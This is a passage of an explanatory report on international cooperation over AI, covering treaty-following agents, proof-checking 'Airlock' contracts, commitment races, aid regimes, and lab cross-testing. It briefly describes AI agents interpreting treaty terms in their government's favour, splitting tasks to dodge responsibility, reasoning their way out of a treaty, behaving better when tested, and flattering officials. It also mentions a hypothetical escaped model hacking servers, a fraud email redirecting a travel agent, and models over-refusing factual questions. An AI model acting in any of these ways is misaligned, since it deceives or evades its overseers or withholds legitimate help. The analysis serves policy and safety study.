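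The minister then asks only for a map of the data centre's network. This request is harder to judge, because looking isn't obviously interfering, although the map would make a later attack easier. A neutral lawyer might put the chance that this breaches the agreement at 30%, while a lawyer working for A might say 8%. An agent that reasons like the neutral lawyer refuses, and one that reasons like A's lawyer draws the map. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would deploy agents that never favoured them when a clause had several defensible readings. The two sides' agents might therefore apply the same clause differently, which the parties could probably tolerate only in minor cases.

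The minister could also divide the job among several agents. One finds out what software the data centre uses, another writes a tool that tests such software for weaknesses, and a third runs the tool. Each might decide that its own part is legal and that another agent is responsible for any breach. Maas and Olasunkanmi list this among the unsolved problems.

The minister could also keep asking, because even a reliable agent is likely to make a mistake eventually. A treaty would probably have to require agents to keep a record of refused orders that someone outside the ministry could see.

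### Interpretation and responsibility

International law already has rules for interpreting treaties, set out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). The United States never ratified the Convention but accepts that it describes existing law. An interpreter should read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter should also consider later agreements between the parties and how they have applied the treaty in practice. If the meaning is still unclear, the interpreter can consult the negotiating records. The rules don't explicitly require the interpreter to be human.

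A bigger problem is that someone could fake the evidence. Maas and Olasunkanmi mention a pro-Russian network that published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence what language models learn. A state could likewise plant false evidence of how governments apply a treaty. In the case above, B might spread the idea that "interfere" covers routine defensive scans, which might lead A's agents to stop protecting A's own networks.

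States could reduce this risk by writing their own rules of interpretation into the treaty. They could define the difficult terms, restrict the agents to an authenticated archive, and set up a tribunal whose rulings the agents would follow. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases in advance, including one like the network map. But if its rulings strayed too far from what the governments had intended, the governments might leave the treaty.

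The parties also need to know who is responsible for a breach. States are responsible for the acts of their official bodies and of anyone acting under their instructions or control. Maas and Olasunkanmi would attribute an AI agent's acts to its state on the same grounds, because the state instructs the agent, supplies its computing power and can switch it off. Some lawyers object, citing an official commentary, that an act of the state must involve "some action or omission by a ...". Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that a person will usually have deployed or instructed the agent, and they advise states to settle the point in the treaty itself.

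They reject making agents legal persons under international law, because that would blur the state's own responsibility. But if the agents' legal status is left open, a clever agent might reason that treaties bind only states, that it is neither a state nor officially acting for one, and that it can therefore ignore the treaty.

### How a state could get round it

Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledged the technical hurdles and judged the agents they knew of too brittle for the job. Small changes in wording can change a model's legal conclusions. The reasoning it writes down may not be what produced its decision, and it may tell its government what the government wants to hear. Some models have also behaved better when they recognised that they were being tested. Newer models reason much better, but the cheating rates that Gray Swan measured in 2026 suggest that obeying the rules is still a problem.

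Even if A's agent followed the treaty perfectly, A could retrain it to ignore the treaty, or replace it. B could check the hash of each model that A declares, but A will want to upgrade its models often, and each new one would need testing and approval. The treaty could instead require any agent that helps build its successor to make the successor follow the treaty too. Maas and Olasunkanmi worry that this would give the agents more access and authority than most states would accept, and that a misaligned agent could abuse them.

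A could also leave its treaty-following agents in place and run other agents elsewhere, in another ministry, a private company or a hidden data centre. The hardware checks described earlier might expose this, depending on how much AI labour the breach needs. Hacking into one data centre might take a single agent on a few chips, which inspectors would probably never find. Secretly automating AI research might take 100,000 agents and a building full of chips. Treaty-following AI therefore looks more useful for limiting AI research than for preventing cyberattacks. It could also suit a promise to share the benefits of AI, because the recipients would soon notice if the payments stopped.

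If A dislikes the tribunal's reading of the treaty, it can dispute the ruling or withdraw. The agents could keep refusing forbidden orders during a notice period of, say, six months, which would give B some warning. That might not help if A could gain a decisive lead in that time.

Treaty-following AI makes one part of verification easier. B mainly needs to know which models A is running, and A could show that without revealing what its officials order them to do. If A used ordinary agents, B would need to know the orders themselves, which A will never reveal.

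### Contracts that require a proof

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system that doesn't depend on the agent's obedience. The agent works inside the Airlock, a program that controls the agent's access to the outside world. Before each action, the agent has to supply a formal proof that the action keeps to the contract in every case that the system's model of the world allows. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, so the part of the system that everyone has to trust can be small.

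In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent can spend at most €2,000, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, then requests a rating for the hotel and gets a 5. The agent can't produce a valid proof that the booking follows the rules, so the Airlock blocks it. A fraudster then emails the agent, asking it to send the passport to another address. The Airlock blocks this too, without having to recognise the email as a fraud. Once the agent has booked the hotels and obtained the visa, it proves that the job is complete. The Airlock then releases a €300 payment that it has held from the start, and the family can't refuse to pay.

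The guarantee covers malicious agents as well as honest ones, and Ciliberto and colleagues checked the mathematics by computer. The parties still have to trust the Airlock's software and its descriptions of what each tool does.

They also have to write the contract in a formal language. A spending limit is easy to express, but a requirement that the hotel suit a family isn't. For requirements like the second, the parties appoint an expert, such as an AI model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its answer as true. The proof then shows only that the expert approved the hotel, and the expert could be wrong.

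For institutions, this method suits narrow, measurable terms. Two labs could use it to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ operations on a training run if all the relevant chips took their instructions through an Airlock. It would be much less useful for enforcing a vague term like "interfere", and it couldn't control a second cluster that one lab kept outside the system.

### Racing to commit first

A state that can bind itself to a treaty might also be able to bind itself to a harsh demand. In the 100-point dispute with a tough B, A can expect 50 from a fight and B 30. Suppose A deploys AI delegates that can't accept less than 69, and proves this to B. B can take 31 or fight for 30, so it takes 31. If B had committed first, with delegates that couldn't accept less than 49, A would have settled for 51.

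Each side therefore wants to commit first. The table shows the results if a flexible party gives way to a locked demand and two flexible parties settle on 60 for A and 40 for B.

| | B stays flexible | B locks in 49 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 60, 40 | 51, 49 |
| A locks in 69 | 69, 31 | 50, 30 |

If both lock in, their demands total 118 points and they have to fight. Suppose A can't see what B is doing and thinks B will lock in with probability *y*. A expects 69 − 19*y* from locking in and 60 − 9*y* from staying flexible, so it does better by locking in unless *y* is above 0.9. The same is true for B. Two sides with a range of peaceful deals open to them could easily end up fighting because both are so good at making commitments.

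DiGiovanni's 2026 article from the Center on Long-Term Risk, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, explores how AI systems might handle this. A could refuse to find out what B has committed to, so that B would have no reason to commit early to try to influence A. This is dangerous because B might also be refusing to find out what A has committed to.

Conditional commitments are less reckless. A's program could demand 69 only if it can prove that B's program would accept, and otherwise settle for 60. That avoids some fights, but it exploits any program that provably gives in, so each side still has a reason to write one that doesn't.

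The parties could also keep their harsh demands but add a renegotiation clause. If the demands are incompatible and both programs contain the clause, the parties switch to a fallback split instead of fighting. With a fallback of 60 and 40, each side gets ten points more than it would from a fight. Locking in would then do little harm, because two harsh demands would lead to the same split as two flexible positions. The parties would still have to agree on the fallback, but even an unfair one is worth having if it lies within the bargaining range.

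Leskelä gives a reason to think that AI systems will find it easier to commit to cooperation than to threats. Checking a complicated commitment takes time and effort from both sides, and the target of a threat can refuse to take part. Simple automatic devices are an exception. The Soviet Union apparently built a system that could launch nuclear retaliation from sensor readings alone, but it told few outsiders, which undermined the system's value as a deterrent.

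States could use this difference when they set up inspections for treaty-following AI. Inspectors could agree to certify agents only against texts that both sides had signed. A could still announce that its delegates would never accept less than 69, but B would have no official confirmation of this.

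## Mutual assistance: helping a rival so that cooperation pays

A party may be able to bind itself to a treaty but not want to. If B would lose more from the treaty than it would gain, B won't join, even with good inspections and AI agents that follow the treaty. A can try to change B's mind through mutual assistance, by offering money, safety methods, warnings or access to benefits.

### How help changes a choice

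Suppose a treaty would cost B 30 points a year and bring it 20, while A would gain 50. B refuses because it would lose 10, even though the two would gain 40 in total. If A pays B 15 points a year toward its cost of complying, B comes out 5 ahead and A 35 ahead. Any payment between 10 and 50 leaves both better off than with no treaty.

Timing also matters, because if A hands over several years' money at once, B can keep it and leave. If A instead pays at the end of each year in which B complied, B gives up the next payment by leaving, so the help makes staying in the agreement more valuable.

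Some help is worth giving even if B promises nothing in return. Suppose B has an old reactor with a 10% chance each year of an accident that would do 200 points of damage to A. Making the reactor safe would spare A an average of 20 points of damage a year, so A should be willing to spend up to that much each year on it.

But each kind of help could have effects that A doesn't want. For example, if B had planned to repair the reactor anyway, A's money frees B to spend its own on missiles or AI chips.

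| Help | How it encourages cooperation | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Lowers the cost of complying | The recipient spends its own savings on weapons or a faster race |
| Warnings | Give others time to limit a shared danger | They reveal a secret, or help an attacker |
| Access to benefits | Makes staying in more valuable | It strengthens a rival, who may then leave |
| Safety methods | Reduce a shared danger | They make racing look safer, or improve a rival's products |

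### Paying poorer countries to protect the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs that manufacturers used in refrigerators, sprays and foam. Rich countries had done most of the damage. China and India expected to make many refrigerators and stayed out at first, even though the Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply.

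In June 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs completely and to set up a Multilateral Fund. It had $160 million for its first three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The Fund pays only what it calls agreed incremental costs, the extra expense of switching to safer chemicals. If a refrigerator factory needs $2 million of new equipment and the new process will save it $500,000, the Fund would pay $1.5 million. Its experts review the figures, which makes it harder for a government to exaggerate them. The committee that approves spending has seven developed and seven developing countries, and a vote passes only with a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can control the money alone.

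Developing countries had given up nearly all CFCs by 2010, and donors had paid in roughly $5 billion by the mid-2020s. Every country has joined the Protocol. In 2022 its scientific panel expected the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

Much besides the money helped the treaty succeed. Chemical companies found substitutes, and members couldn't trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out expensive. The economist Scott Barrett gives these trade restrictions much of the credit. The donors also had an unusually strong reason to pay. American officials estimated in the 1980s that protecting the ozone layer would cost their country about $21 billion and save it trillions, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer.

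Even so, somebody cheated after the Fund agreed in 1999 to pay China $150 million, in yearly instalments, to close its CFC factories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and a year later another team traced about half of the increase or more to eastern China. The Fund had paid to close the factories it knew about, and others had apparently opened. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan detected the gas because it drifts across borders, which would not happen with a secret AI training run. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

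A badly chosen payment can make the original problem worse. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, factories that made a certain refrigerant could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the process gives off as waste. The legal scholar Michael Wara calculated in 2007 that these credits would cost about €4.7 billion, while destroying the gas would have cost less than €100 million. Factories therefore had a reason to make more refrigerant just to have more waste to destroy. Similarly, if a fund paid AI labs to cancel large training runs, labs might announce many runs they never meant to carry out so that they could be paid to cancel them.

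### Securing a former enemy's weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, whose new governments had little money to guard or dismantle them. That month the United States passed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its budget on the problem. The Nunn–Lugar programme continued in Russia for two decades and cost several billion dollars.

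Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range warheads, Kazakhstan about 1,400 and Belarus about 80. By the end of 1996 all three had sent theirs to Russia. In 1994 an American team also flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, enough for more than twenty bombs. By 2013 the programme had helped take more than 7,600 warheads out of service and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles.

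The law required the president to certify that each recipient was committed to spending substantial resources of its own on dismantling weapons, letting Americans verify the work, and avoiding military modernisation beyond its legitimate needs. The Pentagon mostly sent equipment and contractors instead of cash, which made theft harder.

These conditions didn't fully answer the critics, who argued that Russia could spend every rouble it saved on scrapping old missiles on new ones. Russia did deploy a new missile, the Topol-M, in the late 1990s. But a stolen warhead would have endangered both countries, so the United States could still benefit overall even if some of its help indirectly paid for Russian missiles.

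Assistance could also waste money. The Pentagon spent about $95 million on a plant to destroy Russian rocket fuel, then learned that Russia had already used the fuel for space launches. A firm Russian commitment to supply the fuel, with a penalty for using it elsewhere, might have prevented this.

The programme suited a brief period when Russia was poor and both governments feared losing control of the weapons. By 2013 Russia was richer and less tolerant of American visitors, and it let the main agreement expire. In late 2014 it ended most of the remaining joint work on nuclear security inside Russia.

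Ukraine fared much worse. Russia, the United States and Britain promised in Budapest in December 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014. American help had made it easier for Ukraine to give up its warheads, but it did not make Russia's promise more reliable.

### The duty to warn after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced it only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Five months later governments adopted two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The convention on early notification took effect that October, and the one on assistance followed in February 1987.

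The notification convention requires a country to report an accident at once if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape, and could cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The report must include the time, the place and what the country knows about the release. Governments can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

Under the assistance convention, a country asks for particular kinds of help and the others promptly reply with what they can offer and on what terms. The country that asked directs the work on its own territory. Helpers keep any secrets they learn confidential, and the country they help usually can't sue them if something goes wrong, unless it has opted out of that part of the convention. Brazil received help under these arrangements in 1987, after scavengers in Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine and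 four people died.

The weak point is the threshold at which a country must warn others. In autumn 2017, a cloud of radioactive ruthenium spread over Europe. A large group of scientists later concluded that it had most likely come from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia, but Russia denied this. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm people, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report the release. Neither convention sets a penalty for staying silent.

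A government can do better by warning others about an accident than by keeping it secret, even if there is no penalty for silence. Suppose an accident in B looks to A like an attack. If B says nothing, there is a 10% chance that A retaliates and B loses 200 points, an expected loss of 20. If a warning would reveal secrets worth 8 points, B should warn A. But if the chance of retaliation is only 2%, the expected loss is 4, and B does better to keep quiet. Warnings are therefore most likely when the other side will notice the accident anyway, as Sweden did.

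### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China agreed on something similar for AI during Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026. Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese account, which describes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for incidents. The two governments published almost the same text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both countries would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese version calls it AI.

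Neither the United States nor China said which incidents would warrant an alert. Suppose an experimental Chinese model escapes from its developer and starts breaking into American servers. A call from Beijing might stop Washington from treating the break-ins as a deliberate attack, but it would also reveal that China had such a model. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that public statements also didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

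A channel also needs someone willing to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before an emergency. The September agreement on AI at least came with a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported.

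In a speech quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised hopes for November by saying he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. That would go further than warnings, because each country would be helping the other make its models safer.

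Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" and talked about superintelligence without defining it. Bessent then described one concrete result, that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

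It isn't clear whether officials held the promised exchange as a separate session. Bessent didn't discuss the incident channel or the testing methods in the post-summit remarks that AsiaOne reported, so basic questions about thresholds and staffing still seem open. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The United States tightened its controls on AI chips in the same week as the summit, and Bessent said that American labs needed to keep their lead. So far, the two governments have promised to warn each other, which does little to strengthen a rival, but they haven't promised to share the technology.

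### A warning about encryption

On 5 December 2026, the rival companies Anthropic and OpenAI published the same statement (Anthropic, 2026), warning the public that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Both are moving their own systems to newer "post-quantum" encryption, which doesn't have these weaknesses, by the middle of 2027 instead of several years from now.

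The companies probably found this easier than slowing down together because neither gave up much. Each depends on the same encryption as everyone else, so a company that published an attack before its own systems were ready would have hurt itself too. The remedy is also easy to share, because the US standards agency publishes its post-quantum standards openly and a bank in Shanghai can adopt them as easily as one in New York.

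A useful warning has to give defenders enough detail to act on without giving attackers enough to copy. The companies named no algorithm and won't publish their methods. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that bitcoin owners therefore don't know whether the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures is affected. Official warnings on 2 December had also been confusing. The National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while a joint statement from three agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat.

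The larger concern in the Rupture Brief is that two labs and the officials they consult now hold knowledge of the encryption flaws privately. Until other countries replace their encryption, anyone who knows the flaws might be able to read messages those countries think are secure. A general warning helps them, but the United States still knows more than they do.

AI models gave the companies something to warn about, but people decided whom to tell and agreed on the wording. The same seems true of the other arrangements between the labs and between Washington and Beijing, and there is no public sign that an AI system brokered any of them. They are evidence that more capable AI can give rivals a reason to help one another, but they don't show whether an AI mediator could have got them a better agreement.

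### Sharing the winnings

Access to benefits could do more than warnings to change how labs behave. Suppose two equally good labs compete for a prize of 100 points, and each can work carefully or hastily. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is hasty, it wins unless there is a disaster, which has a 30% chance of happening and leaves both with nothing. If both are hasty, their chances are even again, with the same 30% risk of disaster. The table gives lab A's expected points, first when the winner keeps everything and then when the winner must give the loser 30. The last row adds a new safety method that cuts the risk from haste to 10%.

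| | Both careful | Only A hasty | Only B hasty | Both hasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner keeps everything | 50 | 70 | 0 | 35 |
| Loser gets 30 | 50 | 49 | 21 | 35 |
| Loser gets 30, safer methods | 50 | 63 | 27 | 45 |

With no sharing, A does better by being hasty whatever B does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If the loser gets 30, the game becomes a stag hunt, so a public promise to be careful might be enough. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found something similar in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), where teams take fewer risks when they mind less about another team winning.

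The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would have AI companies promise to share extreme profits before anyone knows which company will earn them. In one illustrative scale, a company gives away nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the world's economic output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% of profits between 1% and 10%. If world output is $100 trillion and a company earns $2 trillion, it gives away $209 billion. The money would go to humanity in general, so it would do less to discourage racing than a payment to the losing lab. But it would also benefit people outside the labs, whom the labs' own bargain would leave out.

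A promise to share has the same commitment problem as A's promise of 40 points a year in the five-year example. A company rich enough to owe $209 billion could probably afford to fight the claim in court for a long time, and a dominant state might not have to go to court.

Governments have traded benefits for restraint before. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offers access to peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons. But access can strengthen a rival. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974.

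O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) suggests a comparable bargain for AI, in which the United States and its allies regulate advanced systems, share the benefits widely and keep other countries from undercutting the rules. The leading countries could let members use a model over the internet or give them the model itself. With internet access, they can cut off anyone who breaks the rules, which they couldn't do once they had handed over the model. But a country that runs its hospitals on someone else's model has to worry that the owner will cut it off over an unrelated quarrel, and it may prefer a weaker model that it controls.

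### A promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI went much further and promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of developing AGI might become a race without time for safety. It planned to work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

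This could calm a race, because a leader that expects its closest rival to stop has less reason to cut corners. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the other project shared its values, and whether that project's chance of success was 45% or 55%. The leader's own estimate would be hard to trust, because it could make its rival quit by claiming to be close to AGI.

A lab that stops also gives up its chance of winning. If it has a 20% chance at a prize worth 100 points, it loses 20 points on average, and the Charter doesn't mention any compensation from the winner. OpenAI's investors might not accept that loss. If the leader offered the lab 25 points from its winnings, the lab would gain by stopping, but it would have to believe the offer.

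It is unclear whether the promise still holds. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group, treated it as one of the safeguards at stake in OpenAI's restructuring. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a statement published that April, leaves the promise out. Altman writes only that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for another project. Altman also promises to be open about when and why the company's principles change, but he doesn't explain this omission.

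### Testing a rival's models

Even sharing safety methods, which seems like the least controversial kind of help, can backfire, as the last row of the table shows. With the risk from haste down to 10%, A again does better by being hasty whatever B does, even though the loser still gets 30. Both labs rush, creating a 10% chance of a disaster that careful labs would have avoided. To prevent this, the loser's share would have to rise to about 45. But if the labs were already rushing, the same methods would cut the risk from 30% to 10%. Sharing safety methods therefore makes most sense when a race is already under way.

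Safety methods shared with a rival can also improve its products. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour, partly as safety research. A version of this method later helped turn language models into commercial chatbots.

The recipient may be suspicious too. After 2001 the United States spent nearly $100 million helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons. David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* in 2007 that American officials had debated sharing the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a warhead. They decided not to, and Pakistan suspected that American equipment would contain a secret kill switch. A lab that gets safety software from its main competitor might have the same suspicion.

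Testing a rival's models is a less demanding way to help. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in most respects, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one set of factual tests, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes. Each lab learned about weaknesses that its own tests might have missed.

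Neither lab had to reveal much, because customers could already use most of these models. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its models, accusing the company of breaking the terms of service, but said it would keep access open for safety tests.

A more formal deal between OpenAI and Anthropic to test each other's AI failed. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* revealed the plan in September 2026. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, repeats a report that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons.

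Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests what might have hindered testing between rival labs. A tester learns where a rival's model breaks, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A lab that releases its model despite a warning also creates evidence for anyone who later sues it. Elon Musk, who had suggested a similar idea, said "the liability in that case would be enormous". The first lab to accept testing would take on this risk while its competitors avoided it.

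The nuclear accident conventions deal with some of these problems by protecting secrets and limiting lawsuits against the helpers. Labs could write similar terms into a contract, such as a ban on training with the test results. But labs couldn't stop an injured customer from using a rival's warning in court, and letting them do so would be hard to justify. Ehsan would prefer a rule requiring every lab to accept testing, so that none is worse off for going first. Ehsan also warns that two dominant labs that certify each other might keep smaller ones out without making anything much safer.

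The labs have kept working together. OpenAI said in September that it had been cooperating with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Within days, four consumers had sued over an alleged agreement between the leading companies to slow AI down (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

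## What scientific collaborations show about sharing results and control

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now work together on safety, but each still builds its own models. Some researchers want governments to go further and develop the most powerful AI jointly. They often cite CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as a model. The table compares CERN with two other large collaborations. The Human Genome Project sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, and ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that seven members, including the United States, China and Russia, are building in southern France.

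| | CERN | Human Genome Project | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they share | Accelerators and published results | DNA sequences, ideally within a day | One reactor and the knowledge of how to build it |
| Who decides | Member countries, with one vote each | Scientists proposed the rules and the main funders enforced them | The seven members, unanimously on the biggest questions |
| Who pays | Members, according to national income | Mostly one American and one British funder | The EU pays about 45% and the others about 9% each, mostly in parts |
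| What discourages leaving or hoarding | Notice periods, and no vote for members deep in arrears | Grant conditions and the threat of exclusion | No exit for ten years, and leavers still owe their share of construction |
| How they treat rivals | Worked with Soviet physicists, but cut ties with Russia in 2024 | Let a competing company use the data | Include them as members |

### CERN's shared machines

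European physicists in the early 1950s wanted accelerators that their countries could not easily afford alone. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) commits the laboratory to publishing its results and doing no military work. The convention doesn't require members to reveal anything they consider sensitive for their security.

Countries have reasons to join CERN even though it publishes everything and they could let others pay. Members get a say in what it builds and better access to its jobs and contracts. Waiting to join doesn't save much, because a late joiner has to contribute to what the others have already spent on the machines, and that money reduces the existing members' bills.

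CERN has not kept politics out entirely. Its council suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that collaboration with Russian institutes ended on 30 November 2024. However, CERN kept its agreement with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow. CERN also waived Ukraine's whole contribution for 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the other members covered the shortfall.

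### The Bermuda Principles

In February 1996, about 50 scientists and administrators from five countries met in Bermuda to plan how to sequence the human genome. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who had been sequencing the DNA of a worm, proposed that large laboratories put any stretch of more than 1,000 DNA letters online automatically, preferably every day. Finished sequences would go straight to public databases.

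The rule helped laboratories catch errors and avoid sequencing the same region twice. It also made raw sequences harder to patent, because an inventor generally can't patent something that is already public.

*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) shows that agreement at the Bermuda meeting was weaker than the official reports of a unanimous vote suggest. The geneticist Maynard Olson, who boycotted the meeting, doubted that even a majority had supported the rule. Most attendees also had no authority to bind their governments. The principles lasted largely because the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the human sequencing and made rapid release of data a condition of their grants.

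Germany's research ministry tested the rule by letting laboratories keep data confidential for up to six months, then giving a group of German companies three months of privileged access. In March 1997, the heads of the two American genome programmes wrote that a country with such restrictions was not really participating in the project. A leading German scientist threatened to turn down a grant of nearly DM20 million. By early 1998, the ministry had exempted its sequencing laboratories from the policy, and it later said it couldn't trace any patents to the companies' head start.

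The German companies had a fair complaint. American inventors could apply for a patent up to a year after publication, but many other countries allowed no such delay, so the same rule hurt the German companies more.

Compliance was uneven even among centres willing to share data, and in 1997 some still released it only every three months. The project also had to stop laboratories from reserving parts of the genome and then not sequencing them. It limited each laboratory's claims to about three times what it had released the year before, so one that had released 5 million letters could reserve about 15 million.

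### Competing with Celera

In 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter founded the company Celera Genomics to sequence the human genome in three years, four years ahead of the public project's schedule. Celera planned to sell access to its databases and release data every three months. When the public scientists objected, Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*. The public project asked for more money and decided to produce a rough draft first.

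The public Human Genome Project and Celera announced their drafts of the human genome together in June 2000. Celera could download the public data while restricting access to its own, and its published sequence used both. The public scientists could accept this because they wanted everyone to have the sequence, including companies. By contrast, an AI lab that published its best model would be giving its rivals the product it sells.

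In a 2013 paper, the economist Heidi Williams estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. She compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that were public from the start.

### ITER's shared parts

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev backed the idea of a joint fusion project at their 1985 summit. The project became ITER, and in 2006 its seven members (the EU, the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan and South Korea) signed the agreement to build it. They contribute mostly parts instead of cash, because each wants its own manufacturers to learn how to make them. For example, Europe and South Korea both built sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel, and Europe and Japan both made its largest magnets.

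Dividing construction among members, as ITER does, is an expensive way to build a reactor. In 2006 the members expected to spend about €5 billion on construction and start operating in 2016. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research starts in 2034, and the total cost will probably exceed €20 billion. The pandemic and the difficulty of building the first machine of this kind caused some of the delay, but dividing the work also makes delay more likely. If a reactor needs ten parts and each has an independent 90% chance of arriving on time, all ten arrive on time only about 35% of the time. The parts also have to fit together, and in 2022 ITER had to plan long repairs because some sections of the vessel did not match closely enough to weld.

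However, the same arrangement makes it hard to expel a member. Russia stayed in ITER after it invaded Ukraine and sent a large magnet to France that winter. CERN could run without Russian institutes, whereas ITER would have had to find someone else to make Russia's parts.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

Low military value made these projects easier. CERN's physics had little military use, and governments had declassified most research on this kind of fusion in 1958. A frontier AI model, however, can help plan military operations or find weaknesses in an enemy's computers, and the same model may also write software for a bank.

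The results also lost little of their value when members shared them. A DNA sequence is just as useful to a biologist after a thousand others have read it, unless the biologist hoped to patent it. But if a company spends $1 billion training a model and publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, a competitor can sell the same model without that expense. Some companies publish weights anyway, as DeepSeek did with R1, perhaps because they gain more from attracting users than they lose to imitators. A government that thinks a model gives it a military advantage, though, is unlikely to publish the weights.

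Finally, the cost was more than any one member could or would pay. Even CERN as a whole is struggling to afford its next collider, which would cost an estimated 15 billion Swiss francs, and its management is looking for money beyond the member states. AI partly meets this condition, since a small European country can't build a frontier lab but American companies can each pay for their own. This might change, because Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests that on current trends the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

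All three conditions hold better for AI labs' accident reports and safety test results, which can be useful to everyone without giving away a model. A rule like Bermuda's might work for those, although a lab would want time to remove details that could help an attacker.

### Intelsat and a temporary majority

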